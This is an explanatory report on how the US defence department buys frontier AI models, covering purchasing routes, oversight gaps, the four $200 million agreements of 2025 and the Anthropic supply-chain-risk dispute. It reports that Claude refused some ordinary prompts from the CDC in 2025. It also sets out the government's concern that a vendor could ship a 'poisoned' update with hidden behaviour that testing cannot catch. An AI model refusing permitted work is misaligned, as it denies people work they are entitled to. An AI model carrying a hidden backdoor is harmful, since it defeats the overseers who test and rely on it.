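# How Defence Agencies Buy Frontier AI for Cyber Operations, Data Analysis and Research, and Who Oversees It

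## How defence agencies buy AI, and who can check them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Defence and intelligence agencies buy them from their developers. The best-documented buyer is the US Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025. Most other governments publish far less about these purchases.

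The purchases serve three purposes. Cyber operations include defending an agency's own networks, searching for flaws in software, and attacking in or through foreign networks. In data analysis, a model sorts and summarises material that analysts could never review in full, such as satellite images or intercepted messages. Research includes paying outsiders to invent new AI tools and using models in government laboratories. These categories overlap. For example, a software flaw that a model finds so that engineers can fix it also provides a way into every system that still has the flaw.

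### Why agencies buy instead of building

A handful of companies have the specialist staff and computing power to train frontier models, and they replace those models every few months, while weapons programmes take years. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) therefore tells national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but allows them to customise or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It gives them 120 days to change their purchasing procedures so that their staff quickly get the newest models from several vendors. The stated aim is "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what those staff can use.

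An agency that buys an AI model depends on the company that made it. The agency usually cannot inspect how the model was trained, and the company may object to some of the uses the agency has in mind. The legal form of the purchase greatly affects how much outsiders learn about this.

### Four purchasing routes

A standard contract falls under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing. By default, the agency publishes what it wants to buy, any qualified company may bid, and the agency announces the award, although it can keep sensitive purchases out of public notices. A company that thinks the agency broke the rules can protest, usually to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress. A potential bidder may challenge the terms of a solicitation before the first proposals are due, and a losing bidder may challenge an award,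 generally within 10 days of learning the grounds. GAO's *Federal Contracts Are Highly Coveted* explains that a timely protest automatically pauses work on the contract. The agency can override the pause for urgent need or in the government's best interests, and GAO must decide the protest within 100 days. Regulators plan to revise the entire rulebook through 12 proposed rules and issued the first four in June 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

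An other transaction agreement is a contract outside that rulebook, in which officials and the company negotiate most of the terms from scratch. Congress authorised these agreements for research in section 4021 of title 10 of the US Code and for prototypes in section 4022. "Prototype" is broader than it sounds. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, it includes a pilot or a new defence application of commercial technology, so a trial of an existing AI model can qualify. The agency must meet one of four conditions:

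- at least one "nontraditional" defence contractor or nonprofit research institution takes a significant part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- a senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

A company's "nontraditional" status depends mainly on whether it has recently held contracts under the government's full cost-accounting standards, so large, established companies can qualify. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) lists Microsoft as nontraditional.

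Section 4022 calls for competition "to the maximum extent practicable", but the choice of participants for a modest prototype can also decide who gets a much larger production contract. If an agency chose the participants competitively and they complete the prototype, it may award them the follow-on production work without further competition, even if the original request for proposals did not mention that possibility.

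The public sees less of these agreements than of standard contracts. Spending under them appears in the federal procurement database, but section 4021 of the U.S. Code shields certain company-submitted information from freedom-of-information requests for five years. GAO found that the department's spending through prototype and production agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, yet the department itself could not tell how many prototypes had led to standard production contracts. GAO also warned of weaker oversight of contractors' costs. Officials planned to move ten of the 18 weapon systems GAO examined to standard contracts for production, and gave better insight into costs as one reason.

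Protesting such an agreement is hard. In *Seeking Connection (to a Procurement or Proposed Procurement)*, government-contracts lawyers Solosky and McCarty (2025) describe GAO's role as very narrow. Before an award, GAO will hear a complaint that the agency should not be using this kind of agreement, but it will not review how the agency scored proposals or picked the winner. That leaves the US Court of Federal Claims, which can act only "in connection with a procurement or proposed procurement". Its judges disagree about what the phrase covers. In a 2022 case over ground power units for Army helicopters, a possible later order for 150 units was enough to give the court jurisdiction. In *Raytheon* (2025), the court accepted jurisdiction over agreements meant to give the government a direct benefit in products or services. In *Telesto* (2025), it held that a company can challenge the initial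 choice to use such an agreement, and can challenge again once the agency decides to award follow-on work, with "an effective jurisdictional blackout" in between. Under *Telesto*, a company that loses out unfairly during an AI trial may have nowhere to bring a complaint until the trial is over.

The third route runs through an integrator, a contractor that builds other companies' models into a larger system and sells the whole. Integrators compete for the government's contract, and the winner chooses the model. Public notices name the integrator and may never mention the model. A model company that the integrator passes over has almost no recourse. The AI firm Percipient sued after the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, hired the contractor CACI to improve its computer vision. Percipient argued that the agency and CACI had failed to evaluate its commercial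 product properly, despite a statutory preference for commercial products. Wiley's *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc* (2025) reports that the appeals court held, by seven votes to four, that a would-be subcontractor cannot bring such a case. SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026. The four dissenters in the appeals court thought the statute's plain words let a company with an interest in the alleged violation sue, a reading that would have given AI vendors a way to contest an integrator's choice.

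Agencies can also pay for results or ideas through prizes and research awards. The U.S. Code (2021) lists separate defence authorities for prizes and for merit-based research grants. In a prize competition, the agency publishes rules and anyone who meets them may enter. Reviewers rank the proposals for research awards. Agencies usually announce the winners and keep losing proposals private. Prizes and research awards are not procurement contracts, so GAO generally does not hear protests about them.

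### Ceiling and obligation

Announcements of AI agreements tend to lead with the ceiling, which is the most the government can spend under the agreement. The obligation is the money it has legally committed so far. Suppose an agency signs a two-year agreement with a ceiling of $100 million and obligates $2 million on the first day. Six months later it obligates another $8 million for more work, then orders nothing else. The agreement was worth $10 million to the company, and the government does not owe the other $90 million.

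In real agreements, the gap between the maximum value and the money obligated can be just as wide. The Army gave Microsoft a ten-year agreement for augmented-reality headsets valued at up to $21.9 billion. GAO counted $1.7 billion in obligations from fiscal year 2021 to 2024 across all of Microsoft's other transaction (OT) agreements with the department. The Army has since cut back the headset programme.

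Ceilings still matter legally, because Congress tied approvals for prototype agreements to their expected cost, including all options. Under section 4022 in the U.S. Code, as amended in December 2024, if a project is expected to cost more than $100 million and up to $500 million, the head of the contracting office or an equivalent director must find in writing that the agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a more senior official must find it essential to critical national security objectives, and the defence committees of Congress must receive 30 days' notice. The four AI agreements of 2025 had ceilings of $200 million each, so they fell in the lower range, which requires no advance notice to Congress.

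### Networks and the permission to run on them

A model is of little use to an agency unless it runs where the agency keeps its data. Unclassified defence networks carry everyday business, some of it sensitive, and connect to the public internet through controlled gateways. Secret and top secret material travels on separate networks that have no open connection to the internet and are restricted to people with the right clearance. The Defense Department grades cloud services, which host most frontier models, by "impact level". Level 2 is for public information, level 4 for controlled unclassified information, level 5 for more sensitive unclassified work, and level 6 for secret material. Top secret hosting falls outside this scale and has its own approvals.

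Getting a model onto any of these networks takes two kinds of permission. The cloud service must hold an authorisation at the right level. Then a senior agency official must sign an authorisation to operate for the particular system, accepting the remaining security risk on the agency's behalf. The same official can withdraw that authorisation. Approval at level 5 does not carry over to a secret network, where the vendor or its cloud partner must install a separate copy in an accredited facility, with cleared staff, and go through the assessment again. The assessment covers whether intruders can get in and data can get out, not whether the model gives good intelligence analysis.

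In June 2026 the White House overhauled the cybersecurity rules for national security systems with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12*. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, is now formally the "National Manager" for those systems and can issue emergency directives across government, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

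### The exemption and the directive now in force

Most federal AI falls under rules from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses every year, follow minimum risk practices for AI with significant effects on the public, and stop using such AI if they cannot manage the risk. These rules do not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems as those that handle intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information, or are critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems for routine administration, such as payroll, do not count.

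The exemption applies to particular systems rather than whole departments, so OMB's rules cover a Defense Department payroll assistant but not the same model on an intelligence network. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* notes that OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI has the same exemption. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also excludes national security systems and all AI use within the intelligence agencies from the inventories, which removes the easiest way for outsiders to learn that a use exists.

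NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, is the presidential directive in force for these exempt systems in late 2026. It rescinded and replaced NSM-25, the Biden White House's memorandum *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by September 3. The memorandum does not require officials to publish the policy.

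The memorandum's strictest provisions concern vendors. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors, so a company can't avoid it by selling through an integrator. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year.

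The memorandum is less detailed on civil liberties. It forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads answerable for compliance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that agencies get little guidance on how to comply. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same month as a move towards caution after a period in which technology firms faced fairly few constraints. Both readings can be right, since the White House increased its control over suppliers but left the protections for everyone else mostly as general principles.

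### Who can see a purchase, and who can stop it

| Overseer | Can see | Can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Contracting officers | Offers, negotiated terms, invoices | Can refuse to sign, add no more money, or end the agreement |
| Department lawyers and testers | Planned uses; trial results | Little directly; they advise the officials who decide |
| Inspectors general | Department records and staff, including classified work | Nothing directly; they recommend changes and refer suspected crimes |
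| GAO | Spending data, department records, some vendor records | A timely protest usually pauses a standard contract; audits end in recommendations |
| Congress | Budgets, closed briefings and required notices, including some on cyber operations | Can withhold money or change the law |
| Courts | What the parties put before them | Can block an award or an unlawful act, if someone entitled to sue does so |
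| The vendor | Whatever its contract and the network let it observe | Can decline the deal or negotiate limits; NSPM-11 directs agencies to deny it an off switch |

GAO's right to examine a vendor's records depends on the agreement. Section 4022 of the U.S. Code requires prototype agreements that pay more than $5 million to include a clause letting GAO examine the participants' records until three years after the final payment. The requirement does not apply to a company that signed no other agreement with government audit rights in the previous year, which could exempt an AI company new to federal work. The head of the contracting office can also waive the clause if doing so is in the public interest, but must first tell Congress and GAO why. Members of Congress have proposed further reporting duties for AI contractors.

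Courts have the firmest power to stop a purchase, but they get fewer chances to act than other overseers. Model companies passed over when an agency buys through an integrator cannot sue, and under the reasoning in *Telesto*, challengers cannot sue while a prototype is under way. Citizens and vendors also cannot sue to enforce NSPM-11 itself because, like most presidential directives, it ends with a clause stating that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

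## The four $200 million agreements of 2025

In June 2025 the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the central office for its AI projects, signed a prototype agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In July it signed three more, with Google, Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company). Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, for a combined maximum of $800 million. The latest public procurement records show commitments of about $8 million.

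### What the department bought

CDAO (2025) announced that the awards would help it "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agentic system can take actions as well as answer questions. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* gives the example of a chatbot that can plan a holiday and an agent that can also book the hotel. The only further detail in the department's contract notices is that the companies would build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work such as purchasing. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not specify which missions the work would support.

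The companies gave a little more detail. OpenAI (2025) named three areas: health care for service members and their families, analysis of programme and purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the department's sets limits on that last area, which could cover anything from finding flaws in the department's own software to disrupting attackers before they strike.

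OpenAI listed all three areas under "administrative operations" and said every use had to follow its usage policies. A company official quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) said these policies ban developing or using weapons. The department's notice for the same agreement lists warfighting first. The two descriptions are compatible because much military planning and logistics involves no weapon, but the announcements do not specify who would decide borderline cases.

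Anthropic planned to develop prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on department data and to work on anticipating hostile uses of AI. xAI told Fortune (2025) that it would build custom models for classified settings and provide security-cleared engineers, but it was describing its plans for national security customers in general.

The department already had other ways to use these companies' models. CDAO's announcement mentions an Army system that gives staff a choice of commercial models, and models built into the department's data platforms. The four agreements therefore account for only part of the department's spending on frontier AI.

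### From solicitation to production

A prototype agreement normally begins with a solicitation, in which the agency describes its problem and invites proposals. The procurement records list all four AI agreements as competed through a "program solicitation". But HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial site's copy of the federal record for OpenAI's agreement, does not link to a solicitation and lists the number of bidders as "not applicable". An outsider cannot tell from the record what CDAO asked for, who else applied or how it chose. This matters because the department can skip competition at the production stage only if it selected the prototype company competitively.

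CDAO also had to meet one of the four legal conditions for using a prototype agreement. All four records list the company as a large business, but they also show significant participation by a "nontraditional" contractor, which satisfies one of the conditions.

An agreement with a $200 million ceiling requires a written finding that it is essential to the prototype's success. Until December 2024, the agency's senior procurement executive had to make that finding. Congress then gave that responsibility to the head of the contracting activity, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The department's notices name CDAO as the contracting activity, which seems to place the decision inside the office that wanted the models. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 changed only the spelling of a job title in section 4022, and the section's $100 million and $500 million thresholds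 remained unchanged in the U.S. Code text as of September 2026.

The notices describe "fixed amount" agreements, in which a company usually receives an agreed sum for completing agreed steps, whatever its costs. The public records don't list these steps or any test the prototype must pass. They do give end dates, which have shifted. The department estimated in its notice that OpenAI would finish in July 2026, but a later amendment moved the end of the agreement from June 2026 to June 2027.

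The department can skip a new competition for production only if the company completes the prototype successfully. Section 4022 does not define success, so the department judges it. Suppose CDAO pays a company $2 million for an agent that sorts maintenance requests and decides that the trial worked. It could then seek a $300 million order for the whole department from that company without letting rivals bid.

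An order of that size would need approval from a more senior official. For production work expected to cost more than $100 million, the law requires one of a few specified officials to find in writing that the award is essential to critical national security objectives. These officials include the acquisition chiefs of the military services, two under secretaries and the directors of three defence agencies, but not the head of CDAO. The official must also notify the defence committees of Congress, but only when making the award.

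The department may also give a prototype to another contractor as government-furnished equipment, so a model company's work could end up inside an integrator's product.

Congress has since extended a similar shortcut to more commercial products. According to *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the department may now award production work without competition for any commercial product it first chose through a general solicitation and a technical review. The product no longer has to be "innovative", but the department must still justify the award. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) adds that these awards, too, can be other transaction agreements.

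Anthropic's agreement collapsed in a dispute over limits on military use. The department used Claude until the end of February 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026).

### About 1% of the ceiling

When OpenAI won its award, Breaking Defense contrasted it with other large Pentagon technology contracts, which often spread the headline figure over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. The OpenAI project was due to finish in about a year, which suggested that the Pentagon would spend the money quickly.

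In spring 2026, the journalist Jack Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* put the obligation at $2 million. The procurement record, last modified on March 31, 2026, lists $1,999,999, which is one dollar more than the department committed at signing and about 1% of the $200 million ceiling.

The same record lists $1,999,999 as the agreement's full potential value and marks it "100% funded". The $200 million figure appears only in the department's announcement, which HigherGov reproduces alongside the data. A search of the database for large AI purchases by value would therefore miss the agreement.

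The other three records show $1,999,998 each: HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google, and *HQ08832590015* for AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI's contracting entity, since the date, terms and ceiling match the others and the agreement numbers run in sequence, but the record does not mention xAI. These three copies date from August 2025, so they would not show any later payments. If there were none, commitments to the four companies totalled $8 million against combined ceilings of $800 million.

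The figures show that the $200 million announcements were a poor guide to what the companies had earned. Low spending under these agreements does not prove that the department made little use of the models, because it had other channels and the database covers only unclassified contract actions. OpenAI's separate $3.5 million training contract with US Cyber Command, for example, was already worth more than its CDAO commitment.

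The gap between the ceiling and the recorded value may also affect auditing. GAO's right to examine company records applies only when a prototype agreement "provides for payments" of more than $5 million. The four agreements exceed that amount only if the ceiling counts, rather than just the recorded value. Even above $5 million, if a company's only government agreements in the previous year were other transactions, GAO can examine only the types of records that those agreements opened to audit.

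### What auditors found

GAO has criticised the department's data on other transaction agreements for years. Its September 2025 report covers $62.9 billion that the department obligated through prototype and production agreements in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, 90% of it for prototypes. GAO checked the department's report to Congress for fiscal year 2023, which listed 48 awards as standard production contracts that had grown out of prototypes. It found that only seven were standard production contracts and that most of the others were other transaction agreements. Officials said they had left a field out of that year's data request, and they restored it the following year.

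The department also struggles to show whether these agreements bring in new suppliers, which is one of their main purposes. About 94% of the money went to agreements classed as having significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. The whole agreement counts even if that contractor is a subcontractor with a small share. The department could not tell GAO how much of the roughly $59 billion involved had reached nontraditional companies.

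Spending is harder to trace when it goes through consortia, which are groups of companies and universities that receive projects through a managing organisation. Consortia account for half of the prototype spending. In 2022 GAO found that the department had no systematic way to track which consortia received awards. Records for fiscal years 2023 and 2024 were better, but 395 of the 2,431 that GAO checked still named the managing organisation instead of the member doing the work. CDAO signed its four AI agreements directly with companies, so this problem does not arise, although direct awards can also be hard to trace, as with the AIQ Phase record.

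GAO notes that the department's inspector general had also found that poor data limited its view of these agreements. GAO made two recommendations in 2025, one on tracking production contracts and one on naming the consortium members that do the work. The department agreed with both, and GAO lists them as open.

HSToday reports that an earlier GAO review found officials had followed their own approval rules in nine of 11 prototype agreements. The other two, worth $7.8 million and $10 million, went ahead without the required higher-level review. After GAO raised the two cases, officials reviewed them and found no problem with the awards. Neither GAO sample was random, so the results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for the whole department.

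The Defense Department has been slow to produce guidance specific to buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) drew on the experience of 13 private companies and found that the department had no department-wide guidance for acquiring AI and no concrete plan or timeline for writing any. GAO recommended guidance for the whole department, followed by versions for the Army, Navy and Air Force. By May 2025, a month before the OpenAI award, the department had drafted a decision aid, which was still in internal review. GAO rated the main recommendation "partially addressed". It left the other three open because the services were waiting for the department to act first.

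GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the purchases were at the Defense Department. None of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms on data rights or testing had worked. Defense officials said their policies did not require it, and the department agreed to change them. All 44 contracts and agreements predate the frontier AI awards, though GAO also looked less closely at some highly publicised purchases from fiscal year 2025. CDAO's four trials could produce useful lessons about buying frontier models, but the department had no system for recording them when GAO reported.

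### Searching the records after February 2026

Until early 2026, anyone could search the Federal Procurement Data System without signing in. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the government's procurement websites, closed the search page on February 24 and moved the function to SAM.gov. GSA's *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* says the public can still see the data but now needs an account.

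GSA presented the change as modernisation, with better filters and partial-word searches. GSA's *FPDS.gov Decommissions on February 24, 2026* (2026) directed people who did not want an account to USASpending.gov, which does not require one. That site works for standard contracts, but Poulson reports that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure there, so it would not help someone looking for the four AI agreements.

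Requiring an account is a bigger obstacle for journalists and researchers who collect records in bulk than for someone running a single search. Poulson also describes tight new limits on automated access. An August 2026 notice, *Contract Awards Data and Searching Now in SAM.gov*, said that GSA would retire the old system's remaining data feed before the fiscal year ended on September 30. GSA offers a replacement feed that requires a key.

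The records also arrive late. GovWin's *An Update on Defense Other Transaction Authority and Commercial Solutions Opening Use* notes a 90-day delay before defence contract data become public. The records can also be wrong. OpenAI's record lists the work in Las Vegas, while the department's notice lists it in the Washington area. Poulson adds that a security researcher planted fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI in the official databases to expose a weakness, and that they were still there after the researcher reported them.

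### Speed against competition and disclosure

Prototype agreements were already the department's preferred way to buy software when the awards were made. In March 2025 the secretary of defence had ordered the department to use other transaction agreements by default for programmes on its software acquisition track. CDAO said its awards proved that defence buying "can move at the speed of emerging technology".

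Officials gave GAO some support for this. One said proposals typically arrive one to two months after a solicitation, compared with three to six months for a standard contract. Army officials said internal reviews were at least two months shorter. Another team saved three months or more by hearing proposals in person. Officials and companies can also draft the work plan together, which is useful when neither side yet knows what an AI agent can do in a military office. Saving this much time could mean that staff get a current model instead of an old one.

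But these are officials' own estimates, and they come mostly from weapons programmes. The prototype agreements in GAO's 2025 sample took from about one month to 16 months to award. The department's guide calls it a myth that such agreements are always faster, since every term is open to negotiation.

The argument for using prototype agreements to attract new suppliers is that many commercial companies lack the accounting systems that full defence contracts require, and some will not build them for one customer. This is a good reason to avoid contracts designed for weapons such as fighter jets, but a weaker reason to avoid standard contracts altogether. GAO's 2026 report points out that the standard rules include streamlined procedures for commercial products, which can include AI. Those procedures may be enough for a model that any business can buy. A prototype agreement is more useful when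 the company must build something new, such as a version of its model trained on military data.

What the government gives up also depends on the type of contract it would otherwise have used. One official who had handled a production agreement told GAO that the department would have got a better price under a standard contract, because the company would have had to reveal more about its costs. A streamlined commercial purchase would also have required less cost data than a standard contract, so the government may have lost little cost information by using the AI agreements. The larger losses were in public notice, rights to protest and the standard terms for ending a contract. Some other-transaction agreements let the company withdraw without the government's consent, which is a serious risk once staff depend on its model. The terms depend heavily on the official who negotiates them, and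 one part of the department told GAO it had turned down requests for production agreements because it lacked experienced people to write them.

Safety testing is a further concern. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that independent assessment of companies' claims has always been a core requirement for military systems. Experimental contracts may not require it. A department task force studied generative AI for almost 18 months and endorsed it, with technical guardrails, in December 2024. That was before CDAO set out to buy agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they act on their mistakes.

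At about $2 million each, four parallel trials were a cheap way to compare suppliers, and signing with four companies preserved some competition. The larger risk comes at the production stage, when a small trial that few outsiders could examine may justify a large order without competing bids.

CDAO has continued to experiment with other transaction agreements. In September 2026 it signed one worth up to $100 million in its first year with Red Cell Partners, a firm that creates and funds start-ups. According to *Pentagon partners with venture studio to pilot shared services contract model* (Vincent, 2026), Red Cell covers the upfront costs and its companies earn a share of whatever their AI saves the department, so the price depends on an estimate of what the department would have spent without the AI. A department official told Vincent that it might extend the arrangement to other uses if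 the prototype proves valuable.

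## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a vendor limit military use?

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Defense Department on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the department demanded that the company drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the department designated it a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it allows agencies to exclude the supplier's products. A federal court in California struck down the first designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the second in September.

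### Terms written for the military

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department started using Claude Gov, versions of Claude for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's business partners. The government later had to file its internal papers on its dispute with Anthropic in court, so the public can follow this case more closely than most purchases. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

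Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms restricting how customers use its models, was looser for the department's platforms than for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence, do some kinds of intelligence collection and carry out offensive cyber operations. It never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could select a target and launch a strike without a person deciding.

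The department recorded no security concern about these limits for two years. While the limits were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and CDAO signed its July 2025 agreement with the company.

The dispute began that autumn, in talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". An all-lawful-uses clause replaces the vendor's list of forbidden uses with the single test of whether a use is legal. Suppose military analysts want Claude to combine location records on millions of Americans, bought from data brokers. Anthropic's policy would forbid this, whatever the department's lawyers thought. Under the clause, the analysts could go ahead once those lawyers concluded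 that it was legal, and Anthropic would have no say.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to early March 2026. Amodei thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how serious a mistake could be.

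On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, made the department's bargaining position a general rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". From then on, an exception for Anthropic would have departed from his written policy.

### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, gave the court an account of the meeting that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Hegseth did not suggest that the models were insecure.

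The meeting ended with an ultimatum. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, the department would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Hegseth also raised the opposite possibility, that the department would invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

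Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation online and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have prevented military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

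Afterwards, on Monday, March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum describing the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael messaged Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Later that week the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

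Many civilian agencies had already acted on the president's post. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury cut off access within the week. More than a hundred business customers told the company they had doubts about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they remained in force, would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

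### What Anthropic could see and control

A vendor can enforce a usage policy only if it can detect a breach and act on it. Anthropic had no technical means of doing either on the department's systems.

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values and decline some requests. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. The usage policy is the third layer. On Claude Gov, the monitoring safeguard only records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the department's prompts.

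Anthropic cannot open, change or shut down a copy of its model once the department or its contractor has installed it, according to declarations from two Anthropic executives that the government did not rebut. The company cannot patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the cloud provider and the department test on realistic prompts before the department decides whether to install it.

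If analysts used Claude for mass surveillance on a classified network, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a partner, a leak or the department. Anthropic could complain, refuse to supply the next model or end the deal, but it could not stop the copy already running. The policy worked mainly because officials read contracts and try to keep to them. That may also explain why the department cared so much about a limit Anthropic could not enforce.

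A model trained to refuse a request, however, will refuse it on any network. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version, although nobody at Anthropic had intervened to block them. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the federal court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

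The government's account of the danger changed during the lawsuit. In the March 2 memorandum, and again in a declaration of March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained how deployment worked, Michael dropped the warning in the next declaration and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update, and that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

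The later argument has some technical basis, because testing a large model on sample prompts cannot rule out every hidden behaviour. But the same is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI. The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic as a supplier.

### Two statutes with different wording

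On March 3 Hegseth invoked two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9. Both laws require the official to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to reduce supply chain risk and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but they define that risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence legislation that Congress drafted in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
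| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Effect on the system or product | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" it | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" it |
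| Warning to the supplier | No advance notice required | Notice and a chance to respond before the decision, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

Neither law lets the secretary forbid all dealings between military contractors and a company. Section 3252 covers purchases for the department's national security systems, including what subcontractors supply for them. Section 4713 lets an agency refuse contracts with a supplier and bar its contractors from using that supplier for the agency's work.

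### The California ruling

Lin had already temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. The judge accepted in that opinion that the department could stop using Claude and look for a vendor with fewer conditions (Northern District of California, 2026). The case was about the further steps the government took. Lin kept to that distinction in the final ruling in August and found for Anthropic on most of its claims.

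On free speech, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech. Lin found evidence of the motive in the government's statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in the memorandum that the risk had grown as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

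The government replied that it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had quietly refused the contract term. Lin rejected this because the restrictions had been in place for two years and the papers do not mention a supply chain risk until after the dispute became public. Other government conduct looked inconsistent with a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential. The day after the designation, Michael thought a new contract was close. In the spring, officials were discussing the use of Mythos, Anthropic's restricted cyber model.

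Michael's email is hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might poison its software, but it less clearly proves retaliation for speech. An official who used the designation as leverage to obtain a contract term would also keep negotiating, and would be responding more to the company's refusal than to its press interviews. Lin considered this point and concluded that the government was negotiating with Anthropic in private while punishing it in public. The timing supports that conclusion, because the president's order came a day after Amodei's statement and before the department's deadline had passed.

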